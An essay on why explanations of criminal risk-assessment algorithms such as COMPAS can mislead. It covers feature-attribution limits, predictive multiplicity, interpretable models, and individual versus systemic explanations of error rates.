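### Why an attribution does not answer "what if"

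Access to the model removes much of this uncertainty, but a correct calculation can still mislead. Suppose the file has the invented defendant's birth date wrong and he is really 24. With the correct age, the model gives him a score of 40, which isn't high. But a lawyer who subtracts SHAP's 25 points for age from his original 80 gets 55, which is still high, and may decide that the error isn't worth raising.

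No cleverer reading of the attributions would help the lawyer, because very different models can produce the same ones. Each of these three gives the defendant 80, gives a person with none of the inputs 20, and attributes 25 points to age, 25 to prior arrests and 10 to the missed court date:

| Model | Defendant's score if not under 23 |
|---|---|
| 20 + 10Y + 10P + 10F + 30YP | 40 |
| 20 + 25Y + 25P + 10F | 55 |
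| 20 + 55Y + 55P + 10F − 60YP | 85 |

In the last model, being young or having many arrests adds a lot by itself, but having both adds slightly less than having only one. Correcting this defendant's age would therefore raise his score, even though the attribution for age is +25. Nobody who sees only the attributions can tell which of the three models produced them.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and the reference output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural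 networks that adds up the model's rates of change between a reference profile and the person's. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Under these assumptions, no rule for inferring the model's behaviour near the person from the attributions beats random guessing in the worst case. This includes inferring whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. A rule that correctly detects a rise in the output 70% of the time can also report a rise at least 70% of the time when there isn't one. The reason is much the same as in the table. The model's behaviour near the person can change while offsetting changes elsewhere keep the totals that enter the attributions the same.

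The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that attributions can fail completely at this task, but not how often they fail for the models that courts use. If the analyst knows that the model is a plain weighted sum, as in the middle row of the table, the attribution of 25 is exactly the change that correcting the age would make. The PSA's points before conversion are nearly a weighted sum. The theorem is a problem for complex models, which are also the ones people most want explained.

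Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticized Shapley values on different grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They called an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. They constructed classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, for which an irrelevant input gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

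A small invented example has the same defect. Suppose a tool gives a score of 50 to everyone already under court supervision. Among the others, people with a job score 40 and people without one score 80. A supervised defendant with a job scores 50, and would still score 50 if he lost the job. Take as reference the average over the four possible profiles, which is 55:

- If the software adds supervision first, the expected score goes from 55 to 50. If it adds supervision after the job, the score goes from 45 to 50. The average of −5 and +5 is 0.
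- If the software adds the job first, the expected score goes from 55 to 45. If it adds the job after supervision, the score stays at 50. The average of −10 and 0 is −5.

The explanation therefore attributes a 5-point reduction in his score to his job and no effect to supervision, although supervision alone determined the score. A defender of SHAP can fairly answer, as a matter of mathematics, that the numbers are correct averages and that Huang and Marques-Silva have merely chosen a different meaning of "importance". But a defendant who reads the list will probably think that his job helped him, when it had no effect on his score.

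### Settings that change the answer

Even with one model and one method, the analyst makes choices that rarely appear in the finished explanation, such as which reference person to compare the defendant with. Compared with a young person who has no record and scores 30, the invented defendant gets 0 points for age, 40 for prior arrests and 10 for the missed court date. The earlier comparison with an older man who had three prior arrests gave 40 for age and 0 for prior arrests. Both sets of figures are accurate output from the same software, but a prosecutor could use the first to argue that the score reflects what the defendant did, and the defence could use the second to argue that he is being punished for his age.

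Surrogates have a similar problem with their neighbourhood, and the usual safeguard of reporting fidelity doesn't fully solve it. A linear fit that gives equal weight to all eight profiles is

surrogate = 12.5 + 25Y + 25P + 10F

The surrogate predicts 72.5 for the defendant, 7.5 points below his real score, and it is also off by exactly 7.5 points for each of the other profiles. With the cut-off at 50, it still puts all eight in the correct band. An analyst could truthfully report that the surrogate agrees with the model's high-or-low label 100% of the time, even though it gets every score wrong.

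Subtracting the 25 points for age from the surrogate's own prediction of 72.5 leaves 47.5, which is below the cut-off, but subtracting them from the model's score of 80 leaves 55, which is above it. A reader who sees the model's score next to the surrogate's coefficients, a natural layout for a report, will do the second subtraction and get the wrong answer. At a minimum, an explanation needs to state the reference person or group, the neighbourhood, the surrogate's own prediction for this defendant, and whether the fidelity figure refers to scores or labels. People who control a model or its explanations can also deliberately make the explanations misleading.

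### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanations conflict. They first interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and turned the answers into measures. One is the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common. Stricter measures also require the inputs to appear in the same order, or to push the prediction in the same direction. They then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets, one of which was the COMPAS data from Broward County.

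The methods often disagreed, both on the COMPAS data and on other data. Some pairs that use similar calculations gave similar answers, but others differed about which inputs mattered most or in what order. Criminal records usually supply few inputs, which makes simple overlap between lists of top inputs a weak test of agreement. If a model has seven inputs, any two lists of the top five must share at least three, so 60% agreement is guaranteed even if one list is random. Measures that compare the order of the inputs and the direction of their effects are more informative here.

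Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions from the COMPAS data and asked which they would rely on. Participants tended to favour Kernel SHAP. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Others thought LIME or SHAP was the right choice for tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky because practitioners would reject an explanation that reveals strange behaviour in the model, and finding such behaviour is one of the main reasons for explaining a model.

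Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. When the reference is the young person with no record, the two most important inputs for the invented defendant are prior arrests and the missed court date. When the reference is the older man, they are age and the missed court date. The lists share only one of their two inputs, but each is correct for its own comparison. Agreement doesn't prove much either. SHAP with the no-input reference and the linear fit to all eight profiles both produce 25, 25 and 10, so a lawyer who checked one against the other would feel reassured but would still expect 55 instead of 40.

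### What an approximation is good for

Defenders of these methods reply that an approximation only needs to be good enough for its purpose. A street map leaves out most of the city, but people can still use it to find the station. When LIME showed that a program was sorting posts by words such as "Posting", the exact weight on the word hardly mattered, because it should have been zero. Rudin concedes that many so-called explanations are useful summary statistics, but proposes calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" so that judges and defendants don't mistake them for descriptions of how the model works.

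The reply is convincing when someone states the purpose in advance and can check whether the explanation serves it. A developer looking for strange inputs across thousands of cases can tolerate somewhat inaccurate attributions. A defendant who wants to know whether a wrong birth date changed his risk band cannot, but he doesn't need an attribution to find out. For some purposes, no list of inputs is enough. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current charge into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. An attribution wouldn't show them this, because it covers only the model's inputs.

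The proposed repairs follow the same division. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which they found can work better than elaborate attribution methods. For the wrong birth date, one more run is enough. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep the Shapley formula but link the credit for a group of inputs to whether their values guarantee the output. In the example above, such a rule would give supervision all the credit and the job none. They report that the new definition avoids the known counterexamples. But it is still an attribution, so it doesn't show what the score would be after a correction.

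Both repairs require someone to run the model or inspect it, and in the COMPAS dispute only Northpointe and its customers could do that. Northpointe could have quickly settled the argument about the age curve by scoring a few dozen invented profiles that differed only in age and publishing the results.

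## Equally accurate models that disagree about one defendant

Even if a company published its whole formula and every explanation of it were accurate, a defendant could object, often correctly, that another formula would have served the court just as well and put him in a lower risk band. Many models usually fit the records of past defendants about equally well but give the same person different predictions. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

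A small example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* by Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) shows how this happens. Put in terms of rearrest, it has 100 past defendants and two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, with 25 people for each combination. Police rearrested everyone who had exactly one of the two inputs and nobody else. The court's tool has to be a weighted sum with a cut-off, like a points table, and no weighted sum gets all four combinations right. The best ones get 75 people right, and there are four of them:

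| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | no rearrest | rearrest | rearrest | no rearrest |
| Model 1: high if A or B | low | high | high | high |
| Model 2: high if B without A | low | low | high | low |
| Model 3: high if A without B | low | high | low | low |
| Model 4: high unless both | high | high | high | low |

A defendant with both A and B is high risk under model 1 and low risk under the other three. If the court uses model 1, a faithful explanation of his label is that he has at least one of A and B. He cannot tell from this explanation that his label depended on someone's choice among four equally accurate models.

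### How many people the choice affects

To measure the problem, Marx and colleagues take the most accurate model they can find as a baseline and consider every rival whose error rate is at most ε higher, where ε is a small tolerance such as one percentage point. They define two quantities:

- Ambiguity is the share of people to whom at least one rival gives a different label from the baseline's.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose labels would change if the court swapped the baseline for a single rival.

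In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. When there are only two labels, two models can differ about a person only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. Models of rearrest are wrong about a third of the time, so for them the limit is about two-thirds of defendants, plus ε.

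Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for weighted-sum models on eight American datasets about rearrest and missed court dates. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On the Broward County data that ProPublica had used, it was 44% for rearrest, and discrepancy was 17%. (These figures describe new models that the team fitted to the data, not COMPAS itself.)

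For one person in the Broward County data, the baseline model predicts a rearrest and a rival model with the same error rate predicts none. The two formulas also weight the inputs differently. In the baseline, being 25 or younger has a weight of 0.5, compared with 16.4 for having two or more prior offences. In the rival, the weights are 10.3 and 19.8. Correct feature attributions for a young defendant would therefore give his age almost no importance under the baseline but rank it near the top under the rival.

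A person counts toward the 44% even if only one rival model gives them a different label. For each person, the team's program also searched specifically for the most accurate model that would reverse that person's label. When the team instead fitted 1,100 ordinary regressions with varying settings, ambiguity was only 10%. So 44% of people could have had a different label, but the share who would have had one if another competent developer had built the tool may be much smaller.

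### What happens when the same developer trains the model again

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured something closer to ordinary practice. They drew 101 slightly different training sets from the same records by random resampling, trained a model on each, and compared the 101 predictions for each person. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, agree about the person. If B₁ of the B models predict rearrest and B₀ do not, it is

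self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If all 101 models agree, the result is 1. If 91 predict rearrest and 10 do not, it is 0.82. A split of 51 to 50 gives about 0.5, and the prediction for that person is effectively random, because it depends on which training set the developer happened to have.

With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models gave the minority prediction. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was about 0.5. (A later thesis covering the same work, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), puts this group at about 20%.) The pattern was almost identical across racial groups. Marx and colleagues had found a large racial gap in predictions of violent rearrest, where 72.9% of black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants could get conflicting labels. The two teams used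 different outcomes, types of model and measures, so it is hard to say whether conflicting predictions generally affect one group more.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative scoring tables with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The weights varied considerably between tables, but two randomly chosen tables agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

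The models could have agreed much less often. Singh and Castillo derive a formula showing that 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time could agree as little as 54% of the time if their errors fell on different people. In Catalonia the errors mostly fell on the same people, and the disagreements were concentrated among people near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements increased agreement. They kept only tables in which a worse record never lowers the score and progress in rehabilitation never raises it, which excludes many odd models. Having more good models to choose from doesn't in itself mean more disagreement, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found on other data.

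But unlike Marx and colleagues, Singh and Castillo didn't search for the competing model that disagreed most with each prediction, and they acknowledge that such a search could find more disagreement. Their result makes it less likely that scores are generally close to arbitrary, but about three people in ten still had a label that depended on which of the 78 tables a developer picked.

### Reporting the disagreement, or withholding the score

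Marx and colleagues propose that developers report multiplicity as routinely as error rates. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose reporting it for each person. Their conflict ratio is the share of good models that give the less common prediction for that person, so it runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. They argue that the EU's AI Act gives developers of high-risk systems a legal reason to report this ratio, because it requires them to document accuracy "for specific persons". They also recommend that users of a system involve a human when the ratio is high, although they concede that the Act does not require this.

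Checking for conflicting predictions need not take much computation. On the COMPAS data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that 52% of people had at least one conflicting prediction across a complete list of more than two million good decision trees. A sample of 500 trees already gave 48%. The sample works only if the developer varies the training data as well as the settings. Marx and colleagues varied only the settings in their 1,100 regressions, which is probably one reason they found so little ambiguity with that method.

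A judge already decides every bail case, so "involve a human" changes little there. It is more useful to tell the judge that the score is uncertain, for example by printing a range instead of a single number. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes intervals that cover one person's prediction across all the good models, so a report might give a risk of "35% to 55%". A range would also show when a conflict is trivial. If two models put a defendant's risk at 49% and 51%, a 50% cut-off gives him different labels even though the estimates are nearly the same. But someone still has to choose which models count as "good", and Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, found that the measured disagreement varies considerably with that choice.

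Cooper and colleagues go further and withhold a prediction when self-consistency is too low. They used a threshold of 0.75, which with 101 models means that at least 87 must agree. For random forests on the COMPAS data, almost half of the people would get no prediction. The remaining predictions are better. With simpler regression models on the same data, the share of people wrongly predicted to reoffend fell from 14.7% to 11.4% among non-white defendants and from 12.6% to 8.4% among white ones, though the gap between the groups widened slightly.

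Withholding so many scores would leave judges without help in the least predictable cases, though the scores in those cases were unreliable anyway. On a standard income dataset, the predictions that the software withheld would have been wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary model's predictions across the whole dataset. Cooper and colleagues also tested a version that first averages groups of models, which withholds fewer predictions but makes more errors.

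Singh and Castillo instead give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 tables produces, which they compare to the legal principle of ruling for the defendant when in doubt. Compared with using a single table, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders labelled as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 71%.

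Part of that gain may have little to do with multiplicity. About 55% of the people in the training data reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data, because nobody can confirm that a recently released person has stayed out of prison for five years. Tables fitted to such data will tend to overestimate risk, so any policy that lowers scores will look good. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this effect but reply that every new tool has the same gap in its data.

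### Rudin's argument for a model people can read

Rudin sees the abundance of good models as an opportunity, though others see it as a threat. She argues that if the data allow a large set of accurate models, at least one is probably simple enough to read. In her view, the court should find and use that model, so nobody has to explain a complex one.

This argument makes its conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it, since a large set could in principle contain only complicated models. It is convincing for criminal records because they consist of a few meaningful facts, such as age and prior convictions, and the outcome depends heavily on things nobody recorded, so a complex model has few extra patterns to find. Rudin says that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, and that readable models can even perform better because they help people notice mistakes in the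 data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while fixing data problems that the team had noticed through readable models improved it significantly.

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) fitted a formula with only two inputs, age and total number of previous convictions, to the Broward County data. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

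Rudin's own example is a rule list from CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. This is the entire model:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
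4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS. Rule 2 applies to a 21-year-old with three prior offences, and anyone can see without counterfactual software that he would get the opposite prediction at 24. Anyone can also see that rule 1 predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with a clean record. A court might well find that unacceptable, and it can say so before anyone uses the tool on a defendant.

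A short list also reduces the chance of a clerical mistake. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of answers, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. The share would be about 22% for the 25 items behind the general score alone, and about 9% for the PSA's nine answers.

### How well simple models do on real records

Wang, Rudin and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They used records from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six types of offence over six months and over two years, making twelve prediction problems. Their models give probabilities, which are more useful to a judge than the rule list's yes or no. Black-box models did not perform significantly better than readable models on any of the twelve problems. The readable models generally did better than COMPAS and the PSA, and some fit on one page.

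The comparison with COMPAS and the PSA is somewhat lopsided. The team trained its models on local data and on the outcome it then tested, conviction rather than arrest, while the existing tools had to cope with a place and an outcome for which nobody had tuned them. The comparison between black boxes and readable models doesn't have this problem, because the team trained both on the same records. It is also the comparison that matters for Rudin's argument. (Arnold Ventures paid for part of the study, so the finding against the PSA went against a funder's own product.)

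A separate test in Catalonia used richer data. A recent audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees. Using the same 43 inputs, a simple scoring table was correct about 70.0% of the time and CatBoost about 70.7%, with reoffenders and non-reoffenders weighted equally. Singh and Castillo conclude that the case for the more complex model is weak.

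Dressel and Farid are better known for comparing COMPAS with untrained people. They showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of Broward County defendants and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, close to COMPAS's 65%. If untrained people can predict about as well as COMPAS, a court could reasonably ask why it needs even a simple model.

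Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. Participants read descriptions containing only five facts, nearly all useful, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Judges read long, untidy files and often never learn how a case turned out. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and changed these conditions.

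Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result, with 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. Algorithms did clearly better when the conditions were less favourable to people:

- When the question was violent rearrest, which happened to only 11% of defendants, people scored 83% with feedback and 60% without it, compared with 89% for COMPAS. The participants knew the 11% figure and still overestimated the risk.
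- When the descriptions included ten more facts, about matters such as work and drinking, people ranked defendants no better than before, while a statistical model improved. In one dataset, the half of the defendants whom people considered riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended. For the statistical model it was 80%.

The rankings are stronger evidence than the 89%, because a rule that predicts no violent rearrest for anyone would be right about as often. Lin and colleagues tested lay people. Trained judges may do better, though without feedback they have little opportunity to learn.

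These results also limit what the two-input formula shows. In the Broward County data, age and criminal history provide most of the available information, so two inputs are enough. Where files contain more information, additional inputs can improve the ranking. But the model that used them in the experiment was a logistic regression, a weighted sum whose total the software converts into a probability, so a court that wants more inputs does not necessarily need a black box.

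### Objections to relying on simple models

Some of the evidence may not apply to other kinds of data. Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for tables of meaningful facts, and acknowledges that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, has major advantages with images. If courts started to score the text of police reports or recorded interviews, the comparisons on criminal records would be little help in judging whether a simple model could be as accurate as a complex one.

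Wang and colleagues also found that models trained in Florida or Kentucky tended to perform worse in the other place, and they recommend training each model locally and updating it over time. This applies to black boxes as much as to simple models, but it reduces the appeal of a one-page table that any county could copy. A small county may not have enough records to build its own model.

A company that charges for each prediction can't easily sell three rules that anyone can copy, and Rudin sees policy as the only solution. A philanthropic funder can pay for such a tool instead, as the PSA shows, but courts then depend on someone's willingness to pay for updates.

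In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that because black boxes have no proven advantage in accuracy, the government should have to justify any use of one in a criminal case, and the presumption should favour models that lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand. Their proposal depends heavily on the evidence about accuracy. If a black box proved much better at identifying dangerous defendants, a government could try to justify using it, and courts would have to weigh the gain in accuracy against the defendant's ability to challenge the model.

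A readable model doesn't get rid of multiplicity either. The rival models that Marx and colleagues compared were all weighted sums, yet they could reverse the labels of 44% of people in the Broward County data. Fairness didn't break the tie, because when the team looked for the models with the smallest racial gap in accuracy, 102 of them were still within one percentage point of the best. In the CORELS list, a cut at age 22 instead of 23 might have worked almost as well, and it would have changed the prediction for some 23-year-olds. But a defence lawyer can see where the cut is in a readable model and ask for the reason.

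People can also misuse a score however simple its formula is. Singh and Castillo cite reports from Catalonia that prosecutors opposed parole using a prisoner's original high RisCanvi score, although prison staff had lowered it and given their reasons. Publishing the weights would not have prevented this.

Seeing how a model works doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes, either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only the inputs and its estimate. The estimates were the same in every version.

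People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its estimates but did not follow them more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the weights overloaded participants with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment itself.

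Estimating apartment prices is very different from deciding bail, and the participants had no stake in finding an error. Still, their position resembles that of a judge who has a few minutes to read a one-page report and must combine a score with an unusual file. The experiments did not test the different task of a defence lawyer who recomputes the score afterwards to look for a mistake.

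## Explaining one case and explaining the whole system

A defence lawyer who recomputes a client's score can check whether staff applied the formula to him correctly. To judge whether the formula itself is good, she would need to know what happened to thousands of other people, and that information isn't in his file.

An individual explanation explains why one person received a particular score. The shoplifter's 3 + 1 + 1 is an example, as is everything that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual software produce. A systemic explanation describes how the instrument treats everyone. It covers the inputs and weights, the validation (tests on people whose records the developers didn't use to build the instrument), the error rates for different groups, and who set the cut-offs.

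### Who needs which explanation

People ask different questions about a score depending on what they have to do next:

| Reader | Typical question | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Are the facts about me right, and would correcting one change my score? | Individual |
| Judge | Why is this score high, and how often are scores like it wrong? | Both |
| Defence lawyer | Is there a mistake in this file, or a flaw in the tool that affects my client? | Both |
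| Auditor | Does the tool predict well, and for which groups does it fail? | Systemic |
| Legislature | Should courts use the tool at all, and who should set the cut-offs? | Systemic |

The defendant has the most obvious need for an explanation of a single case. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, points out that people need to know how a decision about them was reached to challenge or appeal it. But some of a defendant's questions go beyond his own case. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the concerns of a system's builders, such as whether it complies with equality law, with those of the people subject to its decisions, such as "Am I being treated fairly?" A defendant can't answer that question from his own file, because fairness depends partly on how other people are treated.

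Judges need both kinds of explanation for professional reasons. Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, lists several incentives for a sentencing judge to ask how a risk algorithm works: she has to give reasons for the sentence, wants to avoid reversal by a higher court, and wants to ensure due process. An explanation of the defendant's score helps her give reasons. But if the tool is unreliable for people like him, his score is a poor basis for a sentence even when it is clearly explained.

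Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) expect community advocates, who support many defendants, to care more about a model's overall limitations than about a single result. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, think after-the-fact explanations have very little value for legislators who want transparency. They share Rudin's preference for interpretable models where appropriate, but unlike her, they warn that these models may be less accurate.

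### From explaining the model to explaining its development

The distinction became prominent in a European debate about whether people have a legal right to an explanation. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, separated "model-centric" explanations, which give everyone the same information, from "subject-centric" ones, which start from one person's record. They divided subject-centric explanations into four types, which for a defendant would answer these questions:

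- What changes to my record would have changed the result?
- Which people in the training data are most like me?
- What do the people who got the same result have in common?
- Does the tool make more mistakes than average about people like me?

Their model-centric explanations include the model's purpose, the source of its training data, its performance on new cases (broken down by subgroup), a simplified account of its logic, and the tests its developers ran for undesirable properties. A court could publish every weight in a points table and still not provide most of this information.

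Edwards and Veale thought subject-centric explanations more promising for someone seeking an individual remedy, since a complex model is easier to describe near one person than as a whole. But they also noticed that data protection law gives rights to individuals, whereas the harm from algorithms typically comes from how they classify groups. They wanted regulators and civil society organisations to have the power to review whole systems, not just contest individual decisions. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) they added that individual rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. That burden is a serious problem for a defendant in jail, who would have to understand the explanation and act on it before his hearing.

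Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish instead between inscrutable and nonintuitive models. A model is inscrutable if people can't understand its rules even when they can inspect them, and nonintuitive if people understand the rules but can't see why they would make sense. A better description of the rules helps only with inscrutability. To judge a rule that is clear but strange, people need to know why it is there. Selbst and Barocas argue that this requires knowing how the developers built the model, including what they tried and rejected and what constrained their choices, so they want developers to document this process.

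The difference between explaining one case and explaining the whole system matters even for a one-page tool like the PSA. A defendant with a past jail sentence of 14 days or more gets two points towards the score for a new arrest. That explanation is complete and anyone can follow it, but only a record of the developers' work could show why the cutoff is 14 days and not 30.

Selbst and Barocas also warn that when people are given a description of a rule, they usually judge it by whether it seems reasonable. This works when a rule is plainly absurd or plainly sensible, but machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed, and intuition is a poor guide to those.

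In *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR* (2020), Malgieri and Kaminski tried to join the two kinds of explanation by proposing three layers: general information about the algorithm, explanations of how it treats groups, and a legal justification of each individual decision. For a bail tool, these might be the points table, the error rates by race and sex, and the judge's reasons for detaining this defendant. The material would come from the impact assessment, a study of risks that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for some uses of personal data. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (2021), they argued that the debate had focused too narrowly on the individual right to an explanation.

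Organising a report in layers makes sense if somebody can act on each layer. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, define accountability as a relationship in which an institution must justify its conduct to someone who can impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. They think isolated individuals lack the information and expertise for this role, and prefer that institutions answer to regulators with real powers. They were writing mainly about private companies, but the argument also applies to courts. A legislature can make a county replace carelessly chosen cut-offs, but a defendant who learns about them can't.

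### One rule, two groups

A small invented example shows how much individual explanations can leave out. An instrument rates everyone with three or more prior arrests as high risk, and uses no other information. Courts release 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and later count the rearrests:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high and rearrested | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
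| Not rated high | 500 | 800 |
| Not rated high but rearrested | 150 (30%) | 240 (30%) |
| Total not rearrested | 550 | 640 |
| Share of these rated high | 200 (36%) | 80 (12.5%) |

Everyone rated high gets the same explanation, "you have three or more prior arrests", and it is true. The counterfactual is also true, because anyone with three arrests would have avoided the rating with two. A feature attribution would attribute the rating entirely to prior arrests, the only input. If an expert switched a defendant's profile to the other group and resubmitted it, the rating wouldn't change. The explanations pass every test of faithfulness, and the rule is so intuitive that few readers would question it.

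Yet the false positive rate, the share of people not rearrested who had been rated high, was 36% in group A and 12.5% in group B. Someone who won't be rearrested is therefore almost three times as likely in group A as in group B to be rated high and face the consequences. An explanation of one person's rating doesn't show this, because the rate depends on everyone's group and whether they were later rearrested, and the tool uses neither as an input.

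Answering the last of Edwards and Veale's subject-centric questions, about mistakes concerning similar people, requires a systemic finding. The report for each member of group A could include the 36% figure, but somebody would first have to calculate it from the records of all 1,000 people.

The opposite error is more common in group B. The tool had not rated 240 of the 360 people rearrested in that group (67%) as high risk, compared with 150 of 450 (33%) in group A. Whether any of this is unfair depends on facts outside the table. Heavier policing of group A's neighbourhoods, for example, would exaggerate the difference between the groups in both the ratings and the rearrests. If the difference in conduct is real, some people would accept the gap in errors for the sake of a useful tool, and others would still object that it rates too many harmless people in group A as high risk. A systemic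 explanation doesn't settle that disagreement, but people need one to know that the gap exists.

### The error rates of COMPAS

The best-known real example is the other half of the ProPublica investigation, which doesn't depend on the disputed regression. Angwin and colleagues obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. According to ProPublica's methods article, it rated 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

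Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both races because black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates, a property usually called calibration. ProPublica's own figures roughly support this: 63% of black defendants rated medium or high reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with those ratings.

Both sides can be right because the black defendants in the data had a higher rate of recorded reoffending. A rating that means the same for everyone therefore puts a larger share of them above the cut-off, including a larger share of those who will not reoffend. When two groups have different reoffending rates and prediction is imperfect, no tool can give its ratings the same meaning in both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in each.

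Judges and defendants need different measures of a risk tool's accuracy. A judge who sees a "high" rating wants to know how often people with that rating are rearrested, which is a question about calibration. A defendant who would not have been rearrested wants to know how often the tool wrongly flags people like him, which is the false positive rate. If a county publishes only one of these figures, either the judge or the defendant lacks the information they need.

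ProPublica's story opened with a pair of defendants, and the pair is much weaker evidence than the rates. An 18-year-old black woman who had taken a child's bicycle with a friend scored 8, while a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for another crime. An explanation of each score would probably put a lot of weight on age, since COMPAS scores fall steeply as people get older. Two cases can't show whether a tool treats black and white defendants of the same age differently, and a vendor could just as easily find a pair in which the tool was right.

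### Why collecting individual explanations is not enough

One explanation shows little about the system, but a large collection might show enough to reconstruct it without the company's help. Defendants could pool their reports, or a charity could collect them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied a more modest version of this plan, in which the auditor only tries to check whether the explanations match the model.

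In their setting, the auditor can't run the model but has a random sample of people, with each person's profile, result and explanation. Each explanation consists of a region and a simple rule that is supposed to hold there, such as "among people aged 19 to 24 with two or more prior arrests, the tool rates the risk as high". To check an explanation, the auditor finds the other people in the sample who fall in its region and counts how many got a different result. The explanation counts as bad if the rule is wrong for more than a tolerated share of the region. The auditor then estimates what share of all explanations are bad.

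The difficulty is finding enough people in each region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the "locality" of the explanations as the share of the population in the smallest region, and prove that the number of cases an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to it. As a rough illustration, suppose an auditor wants about ten other people for each explanation. The auditor needs about 200 cases if every region covers 5% of defendants, but about 100,000 if each covers one defendant in 10,000, which is more than many counties could supply. With too few cases, every auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations.

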